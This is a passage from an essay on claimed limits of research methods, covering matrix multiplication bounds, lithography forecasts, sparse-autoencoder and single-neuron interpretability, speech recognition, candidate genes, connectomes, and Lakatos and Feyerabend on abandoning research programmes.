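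The new proof also discards fewer products. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) points out that when products share a variable, the laser method's zeroing step keeps at most one of them, whereas the new construction keeps them all with a fixed overhead.

OpenAI's proof did not construct an algorithm, but Pass found a version that does. His basic step obtains *c* + 2 polynomial products, one of them only in part, from *c* multiplications. In exchange, one polynomial in each multiplication becomes longer by a factor of about 1 + 3/*c*. Repeating the step in many variables gives any exponent above

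(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(*c* − 1)) / log(1 + 2/*c*)

For *c* = 10 the exponent is 2.367, already below every result of the laser method. It is 2.261 for *c* = 100 and 2.251 for *c* = 1,000. As *c* grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the exponent approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4.

Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, explain why known barriers had not ruled this out. Mathematicians had extended the 2014 result to a general limit on what any one starting object can achieve. But the new proof uses larger and larger polynomials, and this limit falls towards 2 as they grow, so it excludes nothing.

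The same team then proved that no combination of the new ingredients can give an exponent below 9/4. They also identified the inequality that an additional ingredient would have to violate to give a lower one. This limit, too, applies only to the technique, and in October nobody knew whether another method could go lower.

OpenAI answered that on 24 November with a proof that ω is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the argument. The proof assumes that some algorithm beats 9/4 and uses it to repeatedly compress a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. Eventually the network would become smaller than a separate theorem allows, so the algorithm cannot exist.

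The ceiling for the task therefore came eleven years after Ambainis and colleagues presented their ceiling for the technique at a conference in 2015, and is well below it. The new value explains why nobody could reach 2. Maier suggests that it also explains why methods stalled near 2.37, but there was still room between 2.37 and 2.25, and the laser method stalled because of its own limits. The 2014 theorem was a good reason to change methods, but not to give up on the problem.

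The limit on matrix multiplication that OpenAI formalised in the proof checker Lean covers only programs that add, subtract and multiply, and that produce the exact product for all possible matrix entries. It doesn't necessarily apply to the many graph problems that can be solved this way, because there may be faster methods that avoid matrix multiplication.

The exponent also describes only how the work grows. The theorem guarantees that at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions are necessary for every *n*. For 2 × 2 matrices this rounds up to 3, although Strassen's 7 multiplications are known to be the minimum without division. Pass calls his own algorithm "galactic" because its constant factors are enormous. Neither the new algorithm nor the new limit makes a difference to an engineer who wants to multiply matrices faster on a real computer.

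### The physical limit of optical lithography

Engineers often derive a limit from a law of physics instead of a theorem. The law may be exact, but the calculation also needs values that describe the equipment, and those can change. Rebecca Henderson studied one such case, the machines that print circuits on computer chips, which run faster when the circuit patterns are smaller. These machines shine light through a patterned mask and a lens onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical called the resist.

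Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, gives the formula for the smallest pattern that the machine can focus:

resolution = *k*₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and *k*₁ depends on the optics, the resist and other details of the process. In 1977, experts put *k*₁ at about 1 and the largest practical aperture at 0.167. They doubted that manufacturers could use light with a wavelength much shorter than 0.24 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). Dividing 0.24 by 0.167 gives a limit of 1.44 micrometres. The experts expected X-rays or electron beams, which have much shorter wavelengths, to take over before 1990.

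The limit on the aperture seemed to have a physical basis too. A larger lens gives a sharper image but a smaller depth of focus, the distance over which the image stays sharp:

depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength / numerical aperture²

Chip makers of the early 1980s wanted a depth of focus at least three times the resolution. With *k*₁ = 1, the depth of focus is 0.5 × wavelength / aperture² and the resolution is wavelength / aperture. The wavelength cancels out when the two are compared, so the aperture can be at most 0.5/3, or about 0.167. This limit depends on the factor of 3, which was the chip makers' requirement and not a law of optics.

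By the early 1990s, chip makers had learned to control focus so well that a ratio of 1 was enough, which allowed an aperture of 0.5. Better resists and tighter control of production also lowered *k*₁. The table applies the resolution formula with the same wavelength throughout.

| Conditions | Aperture | *k*₁ | Limit (micrometres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of the late 1970s | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.44 |
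| Larger lenses and better focus control | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| Better resists and processes, in production | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| Better resists and processes, in research | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

The limit fell to a sixth of its original value although the formula and the wavelength stayed the same. Forecasters had assumed that machines would continue to focus light with mirrors, which are hard to build with an aperture above 0.167. Machines with glass lenses appeared in 1978. Nikon and Canon, Japanese companies with long experience in optics, then entered the industry and made several breakthroughs in lens design.

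The mistaken forecasts were expensive. IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. The first X-ray machines were meant to print patterns of 1 to 1.5 micrometres, but by the time of Henderson's study, X-ray machines had to reach about 0.1 micrometres to compete.

Henderson also notes that a forecast of this kind can look correct because people act on it. If chip makers had switched to X-rays on schedule, historians could have explained the end of optical lithography by the wavelength of light, and nobody would have discovered how much further the technique could go.

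When Henderson wrote, experts still put the limit of optical methods at about 0.20 micrometres and expected a replacement within three or four years. A later industry plan had optical methods ending after 0.13 micrometres, but Resor, writing in a trade magazine, reports that the plan "didn't last long". According to SemiWiki, optical machines eventually produced the generation of chips that the industry calls 14 nanometres, although that name is not a measurement of the patterns.

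Henderson chose a case in which the forecasts failed, so her case cannot show how often such forecasts are wrong. She also mentions aerospace engineers who used basic physics to predict the limits of the piston engine. The difference may be how many of the numbers in a calculation other people can change.

### When sparse autoencoders can recover true features

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026) contains the closest thing to a proved ceiling for SAEs. Cui, Zhang and colleagues ask when an SAE can recover the exact strength of every true feature in an activation. Their mathematical model assumes that features are in superposition, have strengths that are never negative, occur independently, and are all equally common.

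They argue that an SAE can learn every direction correctly and still get the strengths wrong. In their simplest example, an activation has two dimensions and three features. The first feature lies along the first dimension, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second. If the strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 1.0 − 0.8), or (0.5, 0.2). The SAE outputs strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so it misses the third feature and wrongly ranks the first above the second.

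The reconstruction is nevertheless perfect, because the reported strengths add up to the same activation. The squared error on the true strengths is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28, while the reconstruction error is 0. Cui and colleagues derive a general formula for this difference:

reconstruction error − error on true features = *e*ᵀ(*W*ᵀ*W* − *I*)*e*

Here *e* lists the errors in the strengths, the columns of *W* are the feature directions, and *I* is the identity matrix. *W*ᵀ*W* contains the overlaps between directions. The difference is zero if the SAE gets every strength right or if no directions overlap.

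The limit in this example applies to more than SAEs. Strengths of 0.2 and 0 for the opposing features would produce exactly the same activation as 1.0 and 0.8, so no method that uses only the activation can distinguish the two cases. Later layers of the network can't either, if they receive nothing else. It is debatable whether explaining the network's behaviour requires recovering a difference that the network itself has lost.

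In the other example, the SAE does cause part of the error. Three features point to the corners of a triangle, like the red, green and blue directions, and have strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE outputs 0.3, 0 and 0, which doesn't reconstruct the activation. A slower search would find that 0.4, 0.2 and 0 reconstruct it exactly. But it still wouldn't recover the true strengths, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out.

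Recovery becomes possible when features are extremely rare. As the chance that any given feature is present approaches zero, almost every activation contains at most one feature, so no other feature interferes with it. The correct dictionary then becomes an optimal solution and returns the true strengths. If the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features, this dictionary is the only optimal solution, apart from the order of the latents.

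This condition is stricter than it sounds. If each of 10,000 features is present 0.1% of the time, an activation contains ten of them on average. Researchers commonly train SAEs with 32 or more active latents, which suggests that real activations are far from the case where the theorem guarantees success.

The guarantee of recovery also requires that no two feature directions overlap positively, so each pair must be at right angles or point partly away from each other. A space with *d* dimensions has room for at most 2*d* such directions. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so the limit is 4,608 features, fewer than the 16,000 latents in even its smaller SAEs. Most researchers imagine superposition as involving many more features, with small overlaps, both positive and negative.

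The SAEs in the theorems also use the same matrix to encode and decode, and they have no offset and no penalty for active latents. Leaving out the penalty causes a problem for the general claim that the true directions are optimal. In the triangle example, an SAE with four latents, pointing both ways along each of the two axes, would reconstruct every activation perfectly, while the true directions leave an error whenever certain features occur together. The claim therefore seems to need a further condition, such as a cap on the number of active latents. Without one, recovery would be even harder than the paper suggests, because a wrong dictionary could reconstruct the activations better than the true one.

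Cui and colleagues propose to improve recovery by changing the SAE's training objective. The usual objective counts errors in every position of the activation equally. Theirs gives less weight to errors in positions where more features overlap, so training puts less emphasis on matching the parts of the activation where a good reconstruction is a poor guide to the true features.

They report that the latents these weighted SAEs learned were significantly easier to interpret and more often stood for a single concept. Part of the limit therefore came from the training objective, which researchers can change while staying within the same family of methods. No choice of weights could recover the strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 in the first example, because the activation does not contain them.

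### Questions to ask of a claimed limit

Researchers should first check which methods a claimed limit covers. For example, Zaher and colleagues' argument about curved data covers only SAEs with few active latents. Researchers would have to show that allowing more active latents also fails before calling SAEs as a whole exhausted.

It also helps to list what the calculation holds constant and who might change it. In lithography, lens makers, resist makers and chip makers were each improving a number that the forecasters treated as fixed. The floor that Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4 also depends on conditions assumed to be fixed, and several teams have since worked on changing them.

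A limit matters only if it rules out something the goal requires. The results of Cui and colleagues give good reason to worry to somebody who needs the exact strength of every feature, but much less to somebody who uses an SAE only to suggest hypotheses.

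## Methods that were given up, and whether they came back

When researchers abandon a method, they seldom have proof that it has reached its limit. Usually progress slows, another method does better, and people settle on an explanation for the slowdown. That explanation can go untested for decades, because testing it means supplying whatever the method lacked, and few people will put resources into a method they have abandoned.

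In speech recognition, psychiatric genetics, the mapping of nervous systems and interpretability, researchers eventually returned to methods that had been given up. The questions in each case are what people blamed for the lack of progress, whether anyone named the missing input beforehand, what happened when it arrived, and whether people at the time could have known if the method had plateaued or only stalled.

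### Neural networks in speech recognition

From the 1980s, most speech recognisers used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a sequence of unobserved states, roughly the beginning, middle and end of each speech sound. These models combine the probability that one state follows another with the probability that a state produces the sound recorded in a given hundredth of a second. Engineers usually estimated the sound probabilities by fitting a mixture of bell curves (Gaussians) to each state.

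Around 1990, Hervé Bourlard, Nelson Morgan and others replaced the bell curves with a neural network, which made the system a hybrid. The network estimates how likely each state is, given the sound. The Markov model needs the reverse, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

p(sound | state) = p(state | sound) × p(sound) / p(state)

Since p(sound) is the same for every state, the system only has to divide the network's output by how common the state is. Suppose the network gives 0.30 to a state that makes up 10% of speech and 0.06 to one that makes up 1%. The ratios are 3 and 6, so the sound is better evidence for the rarer state.

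The hybrids worked, but they did not beat well-tuned Gaussian systems by enough to replace them. A few groups kept using them, and others used networks only to preprocess the sound. Speech recognition still had plenty of room to improve. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, found that machines often made more than ten times as many errors as people on clearly recorded read speech. On Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations, machines got about 43% of words wrong and people about 4%.

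Bourlard (1995), in *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, thought that the way speech recognition researchers judged ideas was part of the problem. Engineers had tuned the leading approach for years, so almost anything sufficiently new would do worse at first, and a field that kept only what lowered the error rate would suppress innovation. Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan (1996) developed the case at length in a paper of the same title. The argument is sound, but bad ideas also do worse at first, so it doesn't help researchers choose which poor results to tolerate.

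In *Reducing errors by increasing the error rate*, Morgan, Ellis and colleagues built a hybrid system for news broadcasts and studied how network size interacts with the amount of training data. *Size Matters* (1999) reports the full experiment, in which Ellis and Morgan trained networks with a single hidden layer of up to 4,000 units on up to 74 hours of speech. Errors fell when both the network and the data grew, but the gains were shrinking for the largest systems. A reader in 1999 could have taken this as a reason to buy faster computers or as the start of a plateau.

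Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu at Microsoft largely settled the matter in two 2011 papers. They trained networks with up to nine hidden layers on 309 hours of telephone speech and compared them with a strong Gaussian system trained on the same recordings.

| System | Words wrong on Switchboard |
|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 23.6% |
| Network, one hidden layer of 2,048 units | 24.2% |
| Network, one hidden layer of about 16,000 units | 22.1% |
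| Network, three layers of 2,048 | 18.4% |
| Network, seven layers of 2,048 | 17.1% |
| The same seven layers without pretraining | 17.4% |

With further tuning, the deep network reached a 16.1% error rate, making about a third fewer errors than the Gaussian system. Training data cannot explain the difference, because every system in the table used the same 309 hours, recorded largely in the early 1990s. Hinton, Deng and colleagues also report in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (2012) that a Gaussian system needed about 2,000 hours to reach 17.1%.

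Pretraining, which trains the layers one at a time before training them together, had revived interest in deep networks in 2006, but here it added only 0.3 points. Most of the gain came from depth, which required computing power. The seven-layer network had roughly 45 million weights, whereas the largest network of 1999 had fewer than a million. The newer network also distinguished 9,304 states instead of 54 speech sounds.

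The shrinking returns of 1999 were real, since making a single layer eight times as wide still gained only about two points in 2011. Networks with one hidden layer had probably plateaued, but neural networks as a whole had only stalled. Their supporters had correctly asked for larger networks and the computers to train them, but had not known that the extra units should go into new layers. By 2016, Microsoft's recogniser had an error rate of just under 6% on Switchboard, about the same as professional transcribers.

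### Candidate genes for depression

A method's missing input can also become available and show that there was nothing to find. From the 1990s, psychiatric geneticists chose likely genes in advance and tested whether they made people prone to depression. Their favourite was the gene for the serotonin transporter, the protein that many antidepressants block. In 1996, Lesch and colleagues reported that a common variant of this gene explained 3% to 4% of the variation in anxiety-related traits in a sample of 505 people. In 2003, Caspi and colleagues followed 847 young New Zealanders and found that stressful events led to depression more often in people with the short form of the gene.

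Hundreds of studies followed, with mixed results. Researchers reasonably blamed small samples and crude measures of stress. Small samples were a serious problem because they make weak effects hard to detect. If a variant explains a share *v* of the variation in a trait, a study of *N* people should produce a test statistic of about √(*Nv*), and researchers usually call a result significant above 1.96.

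| People in the study | Statistic if the variant explains 1% | Statistic if it explains 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 400,000 | 63 | 6.3 |

In a study of 400 people, a variant must appear to explain about 1% of the variation for the result to be significant. If the true share is 0.01%, any significant result exaggerates it about a hundredfold. Small studies can therefore produce many positive findings of seemingly large effects from variants that do almost nothing.

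In *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses for Major Depression*, Border, Johnson and colleagues (2019) tested 18 genes that researchers had each studied at least ten times for depression. They used the large samples that earlier studies had lacked, with between 62,138 and 443,264 people. They found no clear evidence that any of the well-known variants affected depression, alone or in combination with stress. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely associated with depression than other genes. The large samples relied on fairly simple questionnaires, but the team calculated that errors in measuring depression were unlikely to explain the result.

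Genome-wide studies needed the same input and benefited from it. They test variants across the whole genome without choosing any in advance, and require much stronger evidence for each because they test so many. The table covers studies of depression by Ripke, Hyde, Wray, Howard and their colleagues, and one by the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium in 2025. The later studies include much of the earlier data.

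| Year | People with depression | Variants or regions found |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 9,240 | 0 |
| 2016 | 75,607 | 15 |
| 2018 | 135,458 | 44 |
| 2019 | 246,363 | 102 |
| 2025 | 688,808 | 697 |

Each genetic variant linked to depression has a tiny effect, and together the known variants still predict it poorly. But researchers keep finding more, as one would expect if depression depends on a great many genes.

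In 2013, an outsider would have had trouble choosing between the two approaches. Candidate genes had hundreds of papers, the genome-wide study had found nothing, and both camps wanted larger samples. The approaches differed in how their results had changed when samples grew a little. Duncan and Keller (2011) had reviewed the first ten years of studies that combined candidate genes with life events in psychiatry. They found that 96% of studies reporting a new combination were positive, but only 27% of replication attempts were. The successful replications had a median of 154 participants and the failed ones 377. If the effects had been real, the larger studies should have confirmed them more often. The genome-wide study's failure, by contrast, was to be expected, because a sample of 10,000 was too small to detect effects of 0.01%, as the table of test statistics shows.

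### Wiring diagrams of nervous systems

In 1986, John White, Eileen Southgate, Nichol Thomson and Sydney Brenner published a nearly complete wiring diagram, or connectome, of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. They sliced worms into thousands of sections, photographed the sections with an electron microscope, and traced by hand 302 neurons and about 5,000 chemical synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal to one another.

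The diagram was immediately useful for modest questions. Martin Chalfie and colleagues had already used it in 1985 to work out which neurons make the worm back away from a touch. But nobody could use it to predict what the whole nervous system would do, and sceptics of larger mapping projects often cited the worm.

*From the connectome to brain function* (Bargmann and Marder, 2013) explains that a wiring diagram omits much of what determines a circuit's activity, including the strength of each synapse, the electrical properties of each neuron and the effects of neuromodulators, chemicals that can spread between cells and change how whole circuits behave. Suppose neuron A activates B and C, and both connect to D. If B excites D and C inhibits it equally, D stays silent. If a neuromodulator then weakens C's effect, D fires, even though the wiring diagram hasn't changed.

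The critics said the missing input was recordings of many identified neurons, preferably made while someone stimulated the neurons one at a time. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) made such recordings in the worm for *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They activated single neurons with light and recorded how the others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from the predictions of a model based on the wiring. Experiments with mutant worms traced part of the difference to signals that bypass synapses. The measured responses also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did.

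Work on the fruit fly was more encouraging. By then, software could trace most of the neurons in microscope images, and people corrected its mistakes. In 2024, an international project published the wiring of an adult fly's whole brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) tested how well wiring could predict neural activity in the fly's visual system. They built a simulated network with the measured connections of 64 cell types, but without knowing the strength of the synapses or the electrical properties of the neurons. They gave all cells of one type the same properties, which left only about 730 unknown values, and adjusted these values to train the network to detect motion. The network's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, although they had used no recordings of neurons in training. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues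 (2024) used an even simpler model of the fly's whole brain, in which every neuron had the same properties. By activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons, they correctly identified neurons that control feeding.

The worm and fly results are less contradictory than they look. The fly models covered sensory pathways whose functions are fairly well understood, and the visual system repeats the same small circuit hundreds of times, so few unknown values remained. The worm experiment compared neurons throughout the head, including many whose function nobody knows. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied the general problem using artificial networks whose wiring they knew exactly. The wiring often wasn't enough to determine the networks' activity, even when they also knew the task, but adding recordings from a small subset of neurons usually was.

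There seems to be a limit to how well a wiring diagram alone can predict the activity of a whole nervous system, much as critics had argued. Combining the diagram with a task or recordings partly overcomes that limit. So although the critics were right about what a connectome lacks, it would have been a mistake to stop mapping connectomes for that reason.

### Single neurons in interpretability

Speech researchers left neural networks because a rival method did slightly better, whereas interpretability researchers stopped focusing on single neurons because they thought superposition made neurons the wrong thing to look at. If a network uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts, no amount of work on individual neurons will separate those concepts. These researchers were claiming that the technique had a limit, and much of the early evidence for that claim came from one image model,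 Inception v1.

Cammarata helped find some of that evidence and now thinks he misread it. One famous example was a neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. Another was a circuit that seemed to spread a car signal across unrelated dog neurons to store it until later layers needed it. According to Cammarata, no later neuron reads out that combination. He never saw another circuit like it and knows of no other published example.

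The mistake may have come from how researchers looked at neurons. To see what a neuron detects, they had a program adjust an artificial image until the neuron responded as strongly as possible. The Chinese technology journalist 高 (2026) explains in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that the model's training photographs contained far more dogs than cars, so these images tended to drift towards dogs. Goodfire's team made the program follow the patterns that real photographs produce inside the network, and also looked for images that suppress each neuron. They found that the cat-and-car neuron responded to sharp V shapes, including fox faces, flames and jets of water, while round objects suppressed it. The "dog neurons" responded to symmetrical things facing the camera.

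An explanation found afterwards is easy to produce, since someone who looks long enough can find a shape common to almost any two objects. The suppressing images make this one more convincing, and Cammarata also ran experiments that could have proved him wrong. When he retrained Inception v1 with later improvements in network design, keeping its size and training data, the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds.

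In a harsher test, he reduced one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. 高 reports that one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two neurons for circles replaced a larger set. This is not the result we would expect if networks combine unrelated concepts when they have too few neurons.

This is weaker evidence against superposition than it seems. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, concepts shared space only when each was rare. Curves and circles occur in nearly every photograph, so the superposition hypothesis might also predict ten clean neurons. A convincing test would have to shrink a layer that detects rare things.

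#### How well the descriptions predict

Today's researchers care more about language models, whose neurons can have positive or negative outputs. Cammarata calls each sign a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. OpenAI's 2023 automated project, which he started, found 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The difference between the two figures does not measure progress, because the models, tools and criteria all differ. Cammarata also warns that the 90% depends on what counts as one job and how many weak responses one includes.

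In his view, many neurons that seem to have several functions started with one and expanded into related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". A sceptic could say that such a neuron is still polysemantic and that its history only explains how it became so. Goodfire directly tested the practical question of whether a short description of a neuron predicts what it will do on new text.

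DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026) describes a test on 200 randomly chosen neurons. AI agents used each neuron's description to write new text that should activate it and similar text that should not. For the descriptions the team could evaluate, 76% of the texts meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, as did 11% of the texts meant not to. These results are good but well short of complete understanding, and a description can pass the test while omitting some of a neuron's functions.

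Tigges and colleagues went further with a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a description of a neuron, a judge could tell text that activates it from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easier than the one in the other experiment, which used similar texts, because a vague description such as "cooking" may be enough to reject a random passage. They also switched neurons off and replaced their strong activations with ones simulated from the descriptions, which repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. Their agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection.

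#### How many neurons a model needs

In the same paper, Tigges and colleagues argue that few neurons matter at any moment. The model has many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. They kept the strongest 7.8% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by a group that posts as inneratom-ai (2026), tested whether this holds for other models. The group allowed the same 2.9% increase in loss and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep. The table gives the results for the four families of dense models, which have no experts.

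| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons required fell with model size in every family, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number required still rose. Explaining one prediction completely means dealing with all of those neurons, so it gets harder as models grow.

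The critics also found that Goodfire's figure leaves out one expert that is always active. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule, or 12% if all of them are ranked together. In two other models with experts, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens. None of this tests the claim that 90% of poles have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to study separately.

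#### Support and doubts from elsewhere

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives a different reason why neurons may have looked worse than they are. Most earlier work described a neuron by the inputs that activate it and ignored what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John", for John the Ripper and the apostle John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

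Some comparisons had also put neurons at a disadvantage by measuring the layer's output, where the neurons have already been mixed together and no single position has a special meaning. When measured before this mixing, neurons can form circuits about as sparse and faithful as those built from SAE latents.

In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on safety tasks. They found that neurons usually detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model. Like SAEs, neurons are therefore usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting known concepts, but using neurons requires neither a trained dictionary nor labels.

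Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, the running total that a language model passes between layers, because information is more crowded there. She does not expect it in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, Goodfire's results provide little evidence about SAEs trained on the residual stream, which include many of the best-known ones.

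Other critics questioned how much the results show. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts they were based on, since interpretability is meant to predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations. He suggested trying nonsense, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because a reader can know what most words in a book mean and still not follow the argument.

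The evidence suggests that researchers gave up on neurons too early, but not that they were foolish to do so. Cammarata found that the original design of Inception v1 still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it, so the neurons people saw were in fact hard to read. Better designs, better tools and AI agents that can run thousands of small experiments all came later, and nobody seems to have predicted that research on neurons needed them.

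Researchers at the time could still have searched for a second circuit like the one with the car and the dogs before building a theory on the first. They could also have given more weight to the explanation Cammarata now defends, which had already appeared in a subsection of a 2021 paper he worked on.

### Why famous revivals are a poor guide

| Method | What people blamed | Was the missing input named? | What happened when it arrived |
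|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks for speech | Too little gain over Gaussian systems | Partly: size, but not depth | Errors fell by about a third |
| Candidate genes | Small samples, crude measures | Yes | The effects disappeared |
| Wiring diagrams | Missing strengths, properties and chemical signals | Yes | Good predictions in some fly circuits, poor ones in the worm |
| Single neurons | Superposition | No | Most neurons became readable, with uncertain practical value |

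Correctly identifying what a method lacked did not predict its success. Candidate-gene researchers knew exactly what they needed, but getting it ended their field, while neural networks for speech succeeded even though their supporters had identified only half of what was missing. How a method responded to small increases in the missing input was a better predictor. Speech networks had improved with every feasible increase in size and data, whereas candidate genes had done worse in larger replications.

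Such cases are a poor basis for estimating how often abandoned methods come back. People retell the story of neural networks because the method eventually succeeded, and hardly anyone writes the history of a method that failed in 1995 and would fail again today. Suppose that 10 of 100 abandoned methods would succeed if somebody supplied what they lacked, and that historians remember 9 of those 10 but only 5 of the other 90. Revivals then make up 9 of the 14 remembered cases, or 64%, although the true rate is 10%.

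In their broadcast-news system, the speech researchers Morgan and colleagues combined a neural network with another unconventional idea, a new way of representing sound called the modulation spectrogram. They could have made the same plea for patience on behalf of either idea. Neural networks took over the field, but the modulation spectrogram never became standard.

There is also a bias in the other direction, since some forgotten methods may only have stalled and never come back because nobody tried them again. A fairer estimate would start from a list made before anyone knew the outcomes, such as every method presented at a speech conference in 1995, and follow each one to the present. It would also have to count methods that failed a second time separately from those that were never retried.

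## How long without progress is long enough to leave

A research group deciding whether to leave a method cannot look up how often abandoned methods come back, because nobody has collected a fair sample of cases. It has only the method's record and the number of years with little progress. In the 1970s, philosophers of science argued about whether such a record can ever justify leaving.

### Progressive and degenerating programmes

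Scientists rarely drop a theory as soon as an observation contradicts it. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Imre Lakatos (1970) described how they keep a "hard core" of central claims and change the less important assumptions around it. He thought this was reasonable as long as the changes predicted new facts and some of those predictions came true. He called such a research programme progressive, and one whose changes only explain away known failures degenerating.

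Newton's theory of gravity gives an example of each kind of change. When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's laws and assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to where he had predicted. Mercury strayed too, so Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan, near the Sun. Nobody ever found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained Mercury's path without it. Le Verrier made the same kind of proposal both times, and astronomers could tell which was right only by searching for the planets.

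For a technique, the closest equivalent of a new fact is success at something its designers did not adjust it for. By this standard, SAEs have a mixed record. Google DeepMind's prediction that SAE probes would work better on unfamiliar texts mostly failed. But researchers studying why language models make things up came across latents that seemed to track whether a model had learned any facts about a person or place. Steering with these latents made the model invent answers it would otherwise have declined to give, or decline to answer simple questions.

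### Feyerabend's objection

Paul Feyerabend argued in *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970) that Lakatos's standard is of no practical use without a time limit, because a programme that is degenerating today may be about to recover. If scientists are free to wait, the standard never requires them to stop. But they can question any limit somebody sets by asking why they shouldn't wait a little longer.

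One of Lakatos's examples shows how long the wait can be. In 1815 the chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weight of every element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at about 35.5, did not fit. Prout's supporters blamed impure samples, but better purification didn't help, and in 1860 the chemist Jean Stas called the idea an illusion after years of careful measurement. About sixty years later, Francis Aston showed that chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37, in a ratio of roughly three to one. The samples had been impure, but in a way that no chemical method of the time could correct. The programme had stalled because chemists lacked the idea that atoms of one element can differ in weight and an instrument that could show it, and nobody in 1860 could have predicted when either would come.

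Lakatos replied in 1971 that he meant his standard for judging programmes, not for telling individual scientists what to do. They could rationally stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival had overtaken it, as long as they were honest about its record and the risk. He added that journals should reject their papers and foundations should refuse to fund their work. Feyerabend considered the permission to stay "anarchism in disguise". The advice to journals and foundations has practical force, but it again raises the question of when they should act.

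*Progress and Its Problems* (Laudan, 1977) distinguishes accepting a theory from pursuing it, two decisions that this debate tends to merge. Accepting a theory means treating it as the best one available, which depends on how many problems it has solved so far. Pursuing a theory means working on it, which can be reasonable even when it has few successes, if it has recently been solving problems faster than its rivals. Suppose one method has solved 200 problems in twenty years but only two in the past year, while another has solved ten problems, all in the past year. An engineer should probably use the older method, while a researcher might prefer to work on the newer one.

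This distinction suits techniques well, because people can go on using a tool that nobody is improving. But it still requires a time limit, because a rate of progress has to be measured over some period. Chlorine would have made Prout's programme look bad over almost any period in the nineteenth century.

### What barren years can show

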